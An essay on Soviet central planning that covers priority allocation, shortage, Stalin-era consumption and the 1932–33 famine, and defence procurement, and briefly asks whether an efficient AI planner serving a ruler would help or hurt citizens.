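# Priority sectors and neglected consumers in Soviet planning, and what the record suggests about an AI planner serving a ruler

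## How Soviet planning decided who was supplied first

The Soviet Union ran a centrally planned economy from 1928, when its first five-year plan began, until it broke up in 1991. The state owned almost all industry, and officials told factories what to make, how much of it and for whom. In a market economy, millions of separate purchases determine this, because a firm that makes what people will pay for can afford to make more. Soviet officials instead matched supply with demand on paper, product by product. When a product ran short, they allocated it by priority, which was high for weapons, space and heavy industry and low for households.

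Soviet engineers built intercontinental missiles, the first satellite and a series of crewed space stations, while shops regularly ran out of ordinary goods. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, was still angry about this in a 2001 interview, which the historian Yergin (2022) quotes. He recalled that the leadership of the early 1980s had planned a commission to "solve the problem of women's pantyhose", and complained that a country with Sputniks and a defence system had no toothpaste or soap powder.

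Soviet consumers may have gone short of soap because their rulers cared about missiles and didn't much care about soap, or because the rulers wanted soap too but couldn't organise its production. Both explanations have some truth, and telling them apart requires knowing how the system allocated supplies.

### Who decided

The Politburo, a committee of about ten leading members of the Communist Party, was at the top of the planning system. Stalin dominated it from about 1932 until his death in 1953. Much of what historians know about its daily work comes from the files of those years, which became available after the Soviet collapse. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005), a survey of research on those files, describes a Politburo that steered the economy through a few large investment decisions and then intervened constantly in the details. One meeting in March 1932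 had 171 points on its agenda.

Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, drew up the national economic plans. Industrial ministries, each responsible for a branch such as heavy industry or aviation, ran the state-owned firms, called enterprises. Orders went from Gosplan through the ministries to the enterprises, and reports came back the same way. In principle, a shoe factory that needed leather waited for an allocation instead of looking for a tannery with leather to sell.

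Gosplan had less power than its name suggests, at least under Stalin. In the early 1930s it employed about 900 specialists. After a 1929 purge of those who argued for realistic targets, it became cautious. It drew up very general plans, told others that it was "not a supply organization", and left the details to the ministries. Gregory and Harrison argue that Stalin kept it mainly as a source of honest information. Ministers were held responsible for results, so they had good reason to exaggerate their successes, whereas Gosplan only had to report truthfully. It became more active in the late 1940s under Nikolai Voznesensky, whom Stalin favoured until rivals created distrust between them and Stalin had him shot.

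High-level plans and decrees settled exchanges between ministries only in broad outline, and the ministries then bargained over the actual goods. Harrison (2005), in *The Fundamental Problem of Command*, calls this "centralised pluralism", a phrase borrowed from the economist Alec Nove.

### How a material balance worked

The planners' basic tool was the material balance, an account for a single good that set out where the year's supply would come from and where it would go. Linz, in *Material Balances*, gives it as an equation:

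production + stocks + imports = use by industry + use by households + exports

Soviet planners fixed prices and adjusted quantities to match supply with demand, whereas in a market prices move until the two match. First, the planners sent enterprises "control figures", which were output targets that reflected what political leaders wanted from the most important sectors. Each enterprise then sent back a list of the inputs it would need to meet its target. Finally, the planners compared these requests with the expected supply and changed one or the other until they matched.

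The balances were hard to draw up because they depended on one another. More steel took more coal and ore, which took more railway wagons, which took more steel. In the early 1930s Gosplan's most comprehensive balances covered only thirty raw materials, eight energy sources and four types of machinery. By 1973 it was balancing 1,943 items, and the economy as a whole needed tens of thousands of balances. To meet deadlines, planners took the shortcut of adding a percentage to what an enterprise had achieved the year before. According to the encyclopaedia article *Command Economy*, which draws on the economist Gregory Grossman, the planners' overwhelming concern was to make the two sides of each balance equal by whatever procedure was quickest. They gave little thought to whether the steel was going to its best use.

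Planners also set the targets high on purpose. *The Changing Soviet Priority Economy* (Hildebrandt and Staugaard, 1991), a study for the American research institute RAND, attributes this to political pressure for fast growth and the hope of uncovering reserves that enterprises were hiding. Linz explains that a manager who met the target could earn a bonus of up to 60 per cent of the monthly wage, so managers asked for more inputs than they needed and understated what their plants could do. The official figures left so little slack that one failure spread quickly. If a tyre factory missed its quota, the plants that made cars, trucks, tractors and bicycles missed theirs, and people who needed a replacement tyre went without.

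### Who lost the steel

Suppose planners have matched the planned supply and use of steel for the year at 100,000 tonnes (the numbers are invented). In July a furnace fails, and they learn that only 90,000 tonnes will arrive. The table compares the Soviet response with an equal percentage cut for everyone.

| Steel, thousand tonnes | Original plan | Shortfall shared by rank | Shortfall shared equally |
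|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supply from output, stocks and imports | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Weapons | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Machinery and construction | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Refrigerators and other household goods | 20 | 10 | 18 |

The refrigerator makers have lost half their steel, although the country as a whole has lost only a tenth. A second accident of the same size would leave them with none, while the weapons plants would still have their 30. Under this priority principle, favoured sectors get their planned inputs first, and the others, such as housing and clothing, absorb every shortfall. Gorbachev spoke of a "residual principle", under which social and cultural programmes got whatever remained in the budget after production had been funded.

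Hildebrandt and Staugaard note that in a very severe shortage, the leadership would accept some cuts even to the highest-priority sectors to avoid economic or political disruption in lower-priority ones. It didn't need to do this in an ordinary bad year.

There was a practical case for ranking sectors, even for planners with no preference for military production. Drawing up new balances in July would have meant reworking thousands of linked accounts with poor information. Prices didn't move, so planners couldn't use them to judge where steel was needed most. With a ranking, an official who knew only that weapons came before refrigerators could still act the same afternoon.

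The priority rule also wasted resources, so some of what households lost benefited no one. The refrigerator factory in the example still has motors and workers for 20 thousand tonnes of steel, and half of them are now idle. Hildebrandt and Staugaard studied this waste with a small input-output model, a table of how much each industry uses of every other industry's product. They cut the capacity of the infrastructure sector and compared three rules for sharing out the damage. When everyone took an equal percentage cut, all outputs fell in proportion. When scarce inputs went wherever they added most to the total value of output, consumption and national product fell by less than that. Under the priority rule both fell by more, and a shock in any sector left resources idle in the non-priority one. The model was a prototype, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure actual Soviet losses.

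### Whose preferences counted

Official statistics split industrial output into two classes. Group A was producer goods, such as steel and machine tools, and Group B was consumer goods, such as clothing and processed food. The label depended on how a product was used, so fuel for a blast furnace belonged to Group A and fuel for a household stove to Group B. Under Stalin, the planners put Group A first because of his industrialisation drive.

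Economists use the term "planners' preferences" for the rulers' ranking of outputs. Under consumer sovereignty, by contrast, households' spending decides what producers make. Soviet households had money and could choose among the goods in the shops, but a long queue for boots did little to bring more leather to the boot factory.

Households also came last because of how planning worked. *Command Economy*, again following Grossman, explains that unpredictable steel deliveries disrupt every plan that uses steel, while unpredictable shoe deliveries annoy people but don't stop the steel mill. Planners spent most of their effort holding the industrial core together, so it helped them to use sectors that supplied little to industry as a buffer. Rulers with gentler aims might well have been tempted to do the same.

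### Shortage and soft budgets

When there aren't enough boots for everyone who wants them at the official price, and nobody may raise it, the boots go to whoever queues longest or knows the shop assistant. In a shortage economy, this happens routinely. The Hungarian economist János Kornai, who had watched planning take shape in his own country, traced it to what he called the soft budget constraint, meaning that the state rescued firms that lost money instead of closing them. Managers who expect a rescue have little reason to economise, so they order as much steel as they can get in case next month's delivery fails to arrive. Because suppliers can sell anything they make, they have little reason to make it well.

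That explains a shortage of steel, but it is less obvious why it should leave shops empty. Some economists doubted that it did, and Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny proposed a simpler explanation, that producers held goods back and kept official prices low so that they could collect bribes from desperate customers. Gregory and Harrison think the archival evidence is against this, and they seem to be right. Producers relentlessly pushed prices up, which is the opposite of what the bribery explanation predicts. Gregory and Harrison also cite Byung-Yeon Kim, who found in Gosplan's files from the years after Stalin that firms were diverting general-purpose goods meant for the shops and using them in production. Households ended up with unplanned savings because there was too little to spend their wages on.

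The Bolshevik government created soft budgets deliberately. In the 1920s, it moved industry from paying its own way to price controls and subsidies because it wanted to direct resources towards industrial and military mobilisation regardless of financial results. Managers still had to argue for a rescue, and the state sometimes cut funds or replaced a manager to keep the others careful.

### Why rank mattered more than the written plan

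In the Stalin years, Soviet economic plans were almost never final. Researchers who searched the ministries' files for final, approved annual plans found only one, for light industry in 1939. All the others were headed "draft" or "preliminary", and practically any superior could change them. In the first quarter of 1933 the Politburo threw out a vehicle plan that its own transport committee had approved, tripled the share of the Kazakh party committee and set aside 90 per cent of the vehicles for the bodies that controlled farm producers. At a meeting of industrial ministers in December 1946, the aviation minister said he would rather have one plan than change it twenty times. Some large enterprises near Moscow told Gosplan's representatives that they hadn't seen an annual plan for years.

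Some targets had to give way partly because planners had mistakenly set more than could be met at once. But Stalin also preferred to leave priorities open. He wrote that the real direction of a plan develops only after it has been drawn up, and he refused to bind himself in advance to rules that would stop him from moving resources later.

Plan figures could change within a week, so it was more useful for a manager to know his place in the queue for supplies. The minister of heavy industry ordered that defence orders go out exactly on schedule. In 1935 military shipbuilders ignored instructions from the highest state authority, on the grounds that these interfered with military objectives. A producer of household goods would probably not have tried this.

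Priority rank did not fully determine who was supplied first. Ranking was of little use if too many things had priority, and the leaders' statements about what came first were often too broad or too specific to apply. Patronage also mattered. Valery Lazarev and Paul Gregory studied requests for vehicles from the Politburo's reserve in 1932 and 1933, and found that political backing helped to explain who got them, while the economic case did not. That reserve was separate from ordinary allocation, so the finding is little guide to how most trucks were distributed, but it does suggest that goods allocated in the name of the state's priorities could sometimes go to people with personal connections.

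### Two causes of hardship

Harrison begins his study of command with a distinction that the economist Abram Bergson drew in 1964. Bergson used "merit" for how well an economy serves its consumers and "rationality" for how well it achieves the ends its directors have set, whatever one thinks of those ends. He measured rationality against planners' preferences, so an economy could be rational in this sense while serving its consumers miserably.

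Soviet households could face hardship for two reasons. A family might have lacked a refrigerator because the rulers wanted the steel for tanks and got them, or because the steel was rusting on an abandoned building site, where it was no use to the family or the army. A rough way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that the planners had carried out the rulers' wishes without a mistake. If the family would still have had no refrigerator, the cause was what the rulers wanted; otherwise, it was how badly the plan worked.

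Real cases often combine bad planning with the rulers' priorities. In the steel example, the broken furnace was a failure, but the refrigerator factory bore the whole loss because of how the rulers ranked industries. The rulers' hurry also led to the overstretched targets that made such failures so damaging. Even the pantyhose case is hard to classify. Leaders who plan a commission on hosiery presumably want some hosiery, which points to bad planning, but they had also inherited half a century of decisions that put steel ahead of hosiery.

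Suppose an efficient planner, perhaps an AI system, took over Gosplan's work. It would still serve the ruler's objective but achieve more of it with the same resources. Would citizens live better because much less was wasted, or worse because the ruler could pursue his aims with fewer obstacles?

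## 1928 to 1941: heavy industry and arms before consumption

Between 1928 and the German invasion of June 1941, Stalin's government rapidly expanded the production of steel, machinery and weapons, largely by holding down household consumption. In the best-known estimates, made by Bergson and cited by Gregory and Harrison (2004) in *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism*, real output (adjusted for price changes) doubled between 1928 and 1937, while real investment quadrupled. Gregory and Harrison add that Stalin shifted nearly 30 per cent of national product from private consumption to investment and government purchases over those nine years.

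Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues calculate in *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (2012) that between 1928 and 1940 the production of pig iron rose by a factor of 4.5, electricity by a factor of 9 and machine tools by a factor of 20. Output per head rose by 80 per cent, and the share of the labour force in farming fell from 74 to 54 per cent.

### What households got

*New Russian Economic History*, a research survey by Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024), reports that Bergson and the economist Janet Chapman both found a fall in Soviet consumption per head and real industrial wages. Consumption fell even though a country that doubles its output could in principle raise both investment and consumption. It returned to its 1928 level only in the late 1940s or early 1950s.

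Real wages fell further than family living standards because a larger share of the population went out to work and many peasants moved to factories, where pay was higher. Some families could live better even as real wages fell sharply. In an invented example, a family that used to live on one wage of 100 roubles now has two, each of which buys what 70 roubles used to buy. Each worker earns 30 per cent less in real terms, but the family has 40 per cent more to spend.

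The economic historian Robert Allen reworked older estimates in *Farm to Factory* (2003) and concluded that urban consumption rose in the 1930s. He counted the Soviet Union among the world's most successful developing countries. *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?*, an essay on the blog Broadstreet, contrasts this claim with much gloomier recent work. The historian R. W. Davies and colleagues objected to Allen's method of estimating the food supply. He treated the farm output left over after other uses, such as animal feed, as food for people, so any error in estimating those uses would also distort his food estimate. Davies and colleagues instead used Soviet surveys of what households ate. They also found that in the late 1930s people held more unspent cash and prices rose at the markets where collective farmers sold produce, and took both as signs that goods were getting scarcer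 in state shops.

Other measures conflict. Stephen Wheatcroft found that calories per head fell somewhat over the 1920s and 1930s, although people grew taller and, outside the famine years, death rates fell. Sergei Nefedov, using the same Soviet budget surveys, found that farm families ate 20 per cent fewer calories in 1937 than in the mid-1920s. Allen himself, in later work with Ekaterina Khaustova, found that industrial workers' real wages in the mid-1930s were little better than before the 1917 revolution. Zhuravskaya and colleagues conclude that average living standards grew modestly at best. That seems right, and Allen could still be right about some urban families while farm families became worse off.

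### What the rulers wanted the steel for

Most Western economists who studied the Soviet Union thought that its rulers wanted growth, meaning the largest possible total output, whatever it consisted of. On this view, they put heavy industry first because it made later growth faster. Steel made into machinery this year, unlike steel made into saucepans, helps to build another steelworks next year. Two Soviet economists of the 1920s, Evgenii Preobrazhenskii and Grigorii Feldman, had developed similar theories, and Western textbooks often credited them with the strategy.

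Kontorovich and Wein (2009), in *What did the Soviet Rulers Maximise?*, argue that pursuing growth for its own sake would have been irrational and that the rulers' main objective was military might. Kontorovich (2013), in *The Preobrazhenskii-Feldman Myth and the Soviet Industrialization*, supports this with Soviet leaders' statements from the time. In 1927 a Communist Party congress adopted directives for the first five-year plan. The first directive called for the fastest possible development of the industries that would supply the armed forces and keep the economy stable in wartime. The directive on how to divide output between consumption and investment came later.

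In 1928 Stalin gave three reasons for rapid industrialisation: the most advanced social system needed the most advanced technology, the country couldn't stay independent without an industrial base for its defence, and farming needed modern equipment. He compared himself with Peter the Great, the tsar who built factories to supply his army. In 1933 he argued that if the plan had favoured consumer goods, the country would have been unarmed and better-equipped enemies would have drawn it into a bloody and unequal war. He made much the same argument in 1946, citing the Second World War as evidence.

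Kontorovich complains that Western historians passed over all this, often without giving a reason. Naum Jasny wrote in 1961 that defence "was not a problem" when the industrialisation drive began, and did not elaborate. The index of Eugène Zaleski's history of early Soviet planning lists macaroni and sausages but not defence.

Speeches are weak evidence of motive, however. A leader who is asking people to consume less has reason to talk about foreign enemies, whether or not he is worried about them. Stalin also often talked about building socialism, and Zhuravskaya and colleagues note that Soviet leaders emphasised living standards and growth in some speeches and military capacity in others. It is also hard to infer motive from economic data, because a new steelworks serves growth, investment and the army at once.

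The timing of the foreign threat also counts against the military explanation. Harrison finds in *The Dictator and Defense* that nobody was planning to attack the Soviet Union during the "war scare" of 1927, and that Moscow knew it. The danger became real after Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931 and Hitler took power in 1933. But a government can arm against a war it expects in ten years, and steelworks take years to build. By 1939, according to Davies and colleagues, the Soviet Union was one of the world's two largest weapons producers.

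Harrison thinks that Stalin's underlying aim was to stay in power, and that he used military force against enemies abroad and repression against enemies at home. Stalin's greatest fear was that the foreign and domestic enemies would combine. In 1927 the secret police recorded workers saying that if a war came they would "get weapons and make a second revolution". This reading helps explain the Great Terror of 1937–38, in which the state executed about 700,000 people for supposed political crimes. Because the arrests disrupted the management of industry, the Terror is hard to explain if Stalin cared only about output. It makes more sense if he was willing to sacrifice output to reduce the risk of a wartime rebellion.

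The rulers' aim mattered a good deal for households. If the rulers wanted growth for the sake of later abundance, low consumption should have ended once the factories were running, but if they wanted arms, it could go on for as long as they had rivals. Kontorovich points out that the share of producer goods in Soviet industrial output kept rising until 1986, when it reached 75.3 per cent. This counts against the promise of later abundance. It is weaker evidence that the rulers wanted arms, because an industry that wasted a lot of steel would also have needed more and more of it.

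Gregory and Harrison take a third position, that Stalin wanted to maximise the surplus, meaning total output minus what workers consumed. Unless war was imminent, he put the surplus into investment first. The surplus is a useful quantity even if one accepts Kontorovich's view, because it had to supply both tanks and blast furnaces.

### Why the ruler didn't pay as little as possible

In Gregory and Harrison's model, which they believe matches how the Politburo thought, cutting consumption to the minimum to enlarge the surplus would have shrunk it.

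They take the number of workers as fixed, since the law required able-bodied people to work and there were always enough jobs. Output depends on the workers' total effort, which varies with how much they consume. At or below the reservation wage, workers stop working or revolt, and effort is zero. As consumption rises above that level, fewer workers are late, drunk or absent. Each increase in consumption adds less effort than the one before, until workers reach the fair wage, above which more pay brings no more effort.

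An invented case makes the trade-off visible. Let W stand for the total consumption of all workers, in the same units as output. The reservation wage is 10 and the fair wage is 50. Between these two levels, effort E and output follow the formulas

E = √((W − 10) / 40)

output = 60 × E

and the ruler keeps whatever is left after paying W.

| Workers' consumption | Effort | Output | Surplus |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
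| 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 15 | 0.35 | 21.2 | 6.2 |
| 32.5 | 0.75 | 45 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 60 | 10 |

A ruler who wanted the largest possible output would pay workers 50 and get 60, leaving only 10 to spend on steelworks or tanks. If he paid them 32.5, output would fall by a quarter to 45, but he would have 12.5 left, the most he can get. Below that level, each further unit he cut from their pay would reduce output by more than one unit.

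The workers in this example consume about a third less than the fair wage because the ruler has chosen the level of pay that suits him, not because anyone has made a planning error. He has more reason to fear paying too little than too much. Paying 50, which is 17.5 too much, reduces his surplus by 2.5, while paying 15, which is 17.5 too little, reduces it by 6.3 and brings him close to a revolt. So even a ruler with no sympathy for his subjects would closely watch what they can buy in the shops.

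### What Stalin actually did

Stalin did pay attention to what workers could buy. The Politburo discussed supplies for workers more often than almost anything else, and he called them one of "the most contested issues" before it. When productivity fell in a city, he took it as a sign that workers there had less to buy than the year before, and personally ordered consumer goods sent to them. The Politburo set retail prices and even decided where to open new shops. Secret police informants reported on strikes, complaints and graffiti on factory walls, which gave the leadership some idea of how close workers were to the limit of what they would tolerate.

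Gregory and Harrison also interpret Stalin's handling of the Stakhanovite movement this way. In this mid-1930s campaign, workers who beat their output targets could earn much higher pay. Gregory and Harrison think Stalin abandoned it partly because other workers started to expect more, which in the model meant that the fair wage was rising. Ranked rations gave the leadership another way to save resources, by protecting the workers it needed most.

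The model might also explain why the Politburo cut its money budget for investment in 1933 and 1937, although construction was central to its programme. Gregory and Harrison think Stalin was following a consistent rule of sacrificing some investment when it threatened to leave workers with too little. They reject the possibility that he had occasional fits of kindness or financial caution, because he was too calculating for that.

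Gregory describes the retreat in more detail in *The Dictator's Orders*. In July 1932 the Politburo asked a commission led by the head of Gosplan to consider a smaller investment budget, and the commission proposed a cut of 10 per cent. Industrial ministers protested, including Sergo Ordzhonikidze, the powerful minister of heavy industry. Vyacheslav Molotov, the prime minister, silenced them by saying that Stalin supported the cut. In September 1933 Stalin agreed to limit investment in 1934 to 21 billion roubles.

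But Gregory's account also gives a motive largely unrelated to workers' patience. Ministries received their investment budgets in roubles, and when they had too many they bid up the price of bricks and cement, so a smaller budget might have built just as much. The commission wanted the money to match the physical work in the plan and to go to the most important building sites, instead of being spread over many unfinished ones. Gregory and Harrison link the two motives by noting that the public would have paid for more expensive construction through taxes or inflation. That is reasonable, but the cuts could also be explained more simply as cost control. Stalin's deliveries to cities with falling productivity are better evidence for the model, because there he responded directly to a drop in effort by increasing consumption.

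### Threats instead of wages

A ruler can also make people work by frightening them. In the model, coercion makes workers supply the same effort for less consumption. Suppose that harsher punishments lower both the reservation wage and the fair wage by 5 in the invented case. The ruler can then pay 27.5 instead of 32.5 and still get an output of 45, so his surplus rises from 12.5 to 17.5. This gain, before he pays for police and prisons, comes entirely from the workers' consumption.

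In June 1940 a law made it a crime to be absent from work for twenty minutes without permission. The penalty was up to six months of "corrective labour", which people served at their own workplace on 25 per cent less pay. Those who quit without permission faced two to four months in prison. Judges were reluctant to convict people for being late, and Stalin personally intervened to make them convict. Zhuravskaya and colleagues count over 13 million people whom courts fined or sentenced to corrective labour under the labour laws of 1940–41 and later wartime decrees.

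Gregory and Harrison (2004) consider it unresolved whether all this enlarged the surplus, and list several ways in which coercion may have defeated its purpose. Frightened workers and managers put effort into protecting themselves and covering for one another, which left less for production. Stalin's officials often punished these loyalties as disloyalty to the state, which made people more frightened. In the labour camps, where coercion went furthest, managers estimated that prisoners produced 50 to 60 per cent less than free workers, although prisoners also had less machinery and worse conditions. Gregory and Harrison suspect that the economy did better after Stalin's successors relaxed the pressure.

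### The famine of 1932–33

Peasants suffered much more than factory workers. The leadership wanted grain to feed the towns and to resell at a profit that would help pay for investment. It thought peasants were refusing to sell enough, and at the end of 1929 it began forcing them into collective farms, where it could more easily dictate what they sowed and how much they handed over. During the 1930s it deported about 2.3 million people as kulaks, its term for richer peasants.

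Stalin could control how much land farmers planted and what share of the crop the state took, but not the harvest. Gregory and Harrison, following Davies and Wheatcroft, describe yields collapsing while the state's share rose. Peasants who took grain from the collective fields to feed themselves risked execution. Davies and Wheatcroft put famine deaths at 5.5 to 6.5 million. Other historians' estimates run as high as 10.8 million, and Zhuravskaya and colleagues use a midpoint of 7.9 million. Ukraine had the most deaths, and Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its people.

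If the leaders had been maximising a surplus with good information, they wouldn't have starved millions of the people who grew the grain. This suggests that they made a terrible mistake, and other evidence supports that reading. According to Gregory, Stalin agreed to lower some regions' grain quotas and allot them more seed when local officials persuaded him that they couldn't meet the quotas. Davies and Wheatcroft reject the historian Robert Conquest's older theory that Stalin created the famine to kill class enemies. They argue that the leaders bungled and then tried to limit the damage.

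While people were starving, the leaders also directed food to those who could still work in the fields and denied it to people already in hospital from hunger. They sold grain to hungry citizens in exchange for gold, which they spent on imports. In May 1933 Stalin told the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that the peasants were waging "war by starvation" against the Soviet state, although, as Harrison points out, most of the people starving were peasants.

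Recent statistical work has made it much harder to blame the famine on the weather. Natalya Naumenko compared death rates across Ukraine with local weather, the speed of collectivisation and other conditions. Collectivisation accounted for up to 52 per cent of the excess deaths, and weather for no more than 8 per cent. Fewer people died in places with industries that the government had ranked as priorities. She also predicted the 1933 harvest from pre-revolutionary data and got a figure close to the official one, which was no worse than an average harvest of the late 1920s. That is hard to reconcile with a collapse in yields and, if she is right, makes the state's demands a larger part of the explanation.

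Zhuravskaya and colleagues say that Naumenko resolves the debate over whether policy or weather caused the deaths. She may well do so, but showing that policy caused the deaths doesn't show that the leaders intended them. The leaders chose collectivisation deliberately, but they could still have badly misjudged its effect on farming.

Andrei Markevich, Naumenko and Nancy Qian address intent more directly. They found that, during the famine years only, death rates were higher where more of the population was ethnically Ukrainian, even outside the Ukrainian republic. The state had also taken more grain from those areas. By their rough calculation, bias against Ukrainians explains up to 92 per cent of the famine deaths in Ukraine and up to 77 per cent across all the regions they studied. They suggest that the regime wanted both to control grain and to punish Ukrainians for their greater resistance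 to collectivisation. This motive is a hypothesis, but a planner who had merely misjudged the harvest would have had no obvious reason to take more grain from Ukrainian areas.

The leaders probably didn't set out to cause a famine, and much of the initial damage to farming was a failure even by their own standards. But they decided who would go hungry once grain was short, and they kept taking it from people who had too little to live on. Better harvest forecasts might have saved many lives by warning the leaders sooner, but they wouldn't have protected people the leaders regarded as enemies.

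### Whether another policy would have done better

Defenders of Stalin's policies have argued that the hardship at least made rapid industrialisation possible. To test this, Cheremukhin and colleagues modelled an economy with two sectors, farming and industry, and worked out what obstacles, or "wedges", would have made a market economy produce the same quantities as the Soviet one. Monopoly is an example, because a firm with no competitors can charge more by producing less, and so hires fewer people. The researchers could then remove some wedges, or replace them with another country's, and calculate what would have happened.

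Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues concluded in the published version of their research, in 2017, that Stalin's government moved labour and capital into industry mainly by removing the monopoly barriers that had held industry back under the tsars. But productivity fell below the tsarist trend, by 10 per cent in farming and 7 per cent in manufacturing. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out, so output per head ended up close to the tsarist trend. In a draft of the same research, they also found no sign of a "Big Push" effect, in which many industries built at once make one another profitable.

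Stalin's economy compares worse on household welfare than on output, because it reached a similar output with a much higher share going to investment, which left less for people to consume. In a 2013 version of the work, Cheremukhin and colleagues estimated that Stalin's policies left people significantly worse off than a continuation of the tsarist trend would have. They also modelled a continuation of the New Economic Policy, the more market-based Soviet system of 1921 to 1928. If productivity had grown by only 0.5 per cent a year under it, Stalin's economy would have caught up in output by the end of the 1930s, but people would still have been better off under the older policy. If productivity had grown by 2 per cent a year, as Japan's did, Stalin's economy would have fallen far behind.

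These results depend heavily on assumptions about productivity in a hypothetical economy. Sergei Guriev, who co-wrote the survey, also worked on the model, so the survey isn't an independent endorsement of it. Ivan Korolev used the growth of other countries to project Russia's path without the revolution, and mostly found that it would have been poorer in the 1930s than the Soviet Union was. His forecasts for that decade vary with the method, and they concern the absence of the revolution rather than what Stalin should have done in 1928. On that question, Allen and Cheremukhin and colleagues agree more than their dispute over consumption suggests. Both found that the country would probably have done better if it had kept the New Economic Policy and never collectivised its farms.

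## 1930s to 1980s: how weapons and space programmes got supplies and quality

In the late 1920s the Soviet Union produced about a quarter as much per head as Britain and a fifth as much as the United States. Yet its arms factories out-produced Germany's in the Second World War and rivalled America's for decades afterwards. In *Hierarchies and Markets*, Harrison and Markevich ask how such a poor country managed this. Part of the answer is that arms factories got steel before other users. But they could still make guns that jammed, so the armed forces also needed a way to refuse bad goods.

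### How defence plants got their supplies

Under Stalin, defence decisions passed through a small committee chaired by someone close to him, such as Molotov. In later decades the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) supervised the defence ministries, while Gosplan and the state supply agency, Gossnab, arranged their materials. The VPK also enforced the priority principle during the year by moving defence plants to the front of the queue in a shortage, as Hildebrandt and Staugaard describe.

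In another RAND study, *Priority, Duality, and Penetration in the Soviet Command Economy*, Ericson (1988) adds that the military had the right to take machines, workers or materials from other sectors if it lacked those it needed to meet its targets.

Soviet archives, which opened after he wrote, suggest that the army had less power over its own suppliers. Harrison and Simonov (2000), in *Voenpriemka* (the Russian term for the military's acceptance of goods from industry), found that army buyers in the 1930s haggled with factories every January and February over orders the factories didn't want. Military work brought closer supervision, and the army asked for spare parts and small batches, while managers preferred long runs of one product. In 1935 the navy dropped some items from its purchasing plan partly because industry refused to make them. So a weapons factory could have a strong claim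 on steel that others needed without reliably doing what the army wanted.

Defence plants also kept reserve machines and stocks idle in peacetime so that they could raise output quickly in a war. Some civilian factories had wider production lines than they needed, or were located where bombers would struggle to reach them. Ericson notes that such flexibility reduces peacetime output, because equipment that can switch between tractors and tanks usually makes either one at a higher cost than specialised equipment would.

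High-priority plants could offer better pay and bonuses, had first pick of skilled workers, and had more money for research. Some of their staff lived in closed towns built for the work.

Finally, many defence plants made their own components and machinery so that a late delivery from a civilian supplier couldn't stop production. But military and civilian industry were never completely separate. Harrison and Markevich report that military orders made up 16 per cent of the output of civilian engineering factories in 1938, and that the 1939 plan for shell parts listed eighteen civilian ministries as subcontractors. Military factories also still made civilian goods, which were about a fifth of their output in 1938.

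### A model of priority

Ericson used a simple model to work out how these arrangements affected the rest of the economy. It has two sectors, one for weapons and heavy industry and one for everything else, and each uses some of the other's output. The planner must deliver a fixed military output, D, whatever goes wrong, and subject to that he produces as much civilian output as he can.

Take an invented economy in which each unit of either good uses up 0.2 units of the other and one unit of labour. There are 100 units of labour, and D is 30. If the civilian sector produces C units in all and the military sector M, then

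C + M = 100 (all labour is in use)

M − 0.2C = 30 (military output after civilian industry has taken its inputs)

These give C = 58.3 and M = 41.7. After the military sector takes its inputs, C − 0.2M = 50 units are left for civilian use.

Now suppose that bad weather or worn-out machinery raises the labour needed for every unit by 10 per cent, in both sectors alike.

| | Normal year | Bad year, military output fixed | Bad year, equal cuts |
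|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Military output | 30 | 30 | 27.3 |
| Civilian output | 50 | 42.7 | 45.5 |
| Total | 80 | 72.7 | 72.7 |

The whole economy has lost 9.1 per cent of its output, but the civilian sector has lost 14.5 per cent. Civilian factories in this example are no worse run than military ones, but they look less reliable because they bear the losses from bad luck in both sectors.

The model also explains why heavy industry held idle capacity. Suppose labour needs are normal but civilian factories unexpectedly need 0.3 units of heavy-industry goods per unit of output instead of 0.2. To deliver 30 units to the military and as much as possible to civilians, the military sector has to produce 46.2 units in total. A planner who wants to be ready for such a year must build enough plant to produce 46.2 units, although a normal year uses only 41.7.

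One could get the same results from an ordinary economic model by assuming that the planner values weapons very highly, and Ericson concedes this for his simple case. He objects that such a model can explain any outcome at all, since nobody can observe the planner's preferences and the economist is free to choose whichever ones fit. A fixed D commits the economist to more. Ericson draws five predictions from it:

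- Output is more erratic, compared with plan, in non-priority sectors than in priority ones.
- Priority sectors hold more idle capacity.
- Priority sectors choose their mix of inputs with little regard to what those inputs are worth elsewhere.
- Supplies to priority sectors stay steady when the rest of the economy fluctuates.
- Priority sectors produce less from workers and machines of a given quality, perhaps because they have to stay flexible.

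Official prices help to explain the third. Heavy industrial goods seem to have been underpriced, so even a weapons plant that tried to keep its costs down would have used too many of them.

Ericson didn't test these predictions, and the evidence on them is mixed. The historian Paul Gregory found that defence plants fulfilled their plans and contracts rather poorly, which doesn't fit well with a model in which the military always gets what it was promised. In 1943 an official in the ministry for the tank industry blamed missed deliveries partly on power cuts and fuel shortages, so even tank factories in wartime didn't have fully protected supplies.

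D is also hard to observe. When weapons purchases slowed in the mid-1970s, Ericson suggested that the leaders had decided they needed fewer weapons. They may have, but if any fall in weapons output can be explained as a change of mind, his model has some of the flexibility he disliked in the alternative. Comparing deliveries with plans the leaders had already set is a fairer test, and on that test Gregory's finding is evidence against Ericson's model. That evidence is weaker if the plants were making the weapons and the army was rejecting them, as often happened.

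### Why a monopoly seller ships bad goods

Soviet buyers usually couldn't switch suppliers after a bad purchase, so learning from it did them little good. Weapons are also hard to judge in advance, because firing a shell to test it destroys it, and a firing range isn't much like a battle. Economists call products that a buyer can judge properly only by using them "experience goods". *Quality, experience, and monopoly* (Markevich and Harrison, 2006) argues that a buyer stuck with one seller should inspect such goods more carefully before paying, however expensive that is.

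Soviet factories had a strong incentive to skimp on quality because their plans specified output in roubles. Outsiders could easily check prices and quantities but found it harder to prove poor workmanship.

Harrison and Markevich, in *The Soviet Market for Weapons*, work through an example with guns. The army has 100,000 roubles. A good gun costs industry 1,000 roubles to make and is worth the same to the army, while a bad one costs 500 and is worth only 250. The two sides agree on 100 good guns. Finding another supplier would cost the army 45,000 roubles, so industry can cheat the army by up to that much before it goes elsewhere. Industry delivers 40 good guns and 60 bad ones. The number of guns matches the contract, but they are worth only 55,000 roubles to the army.

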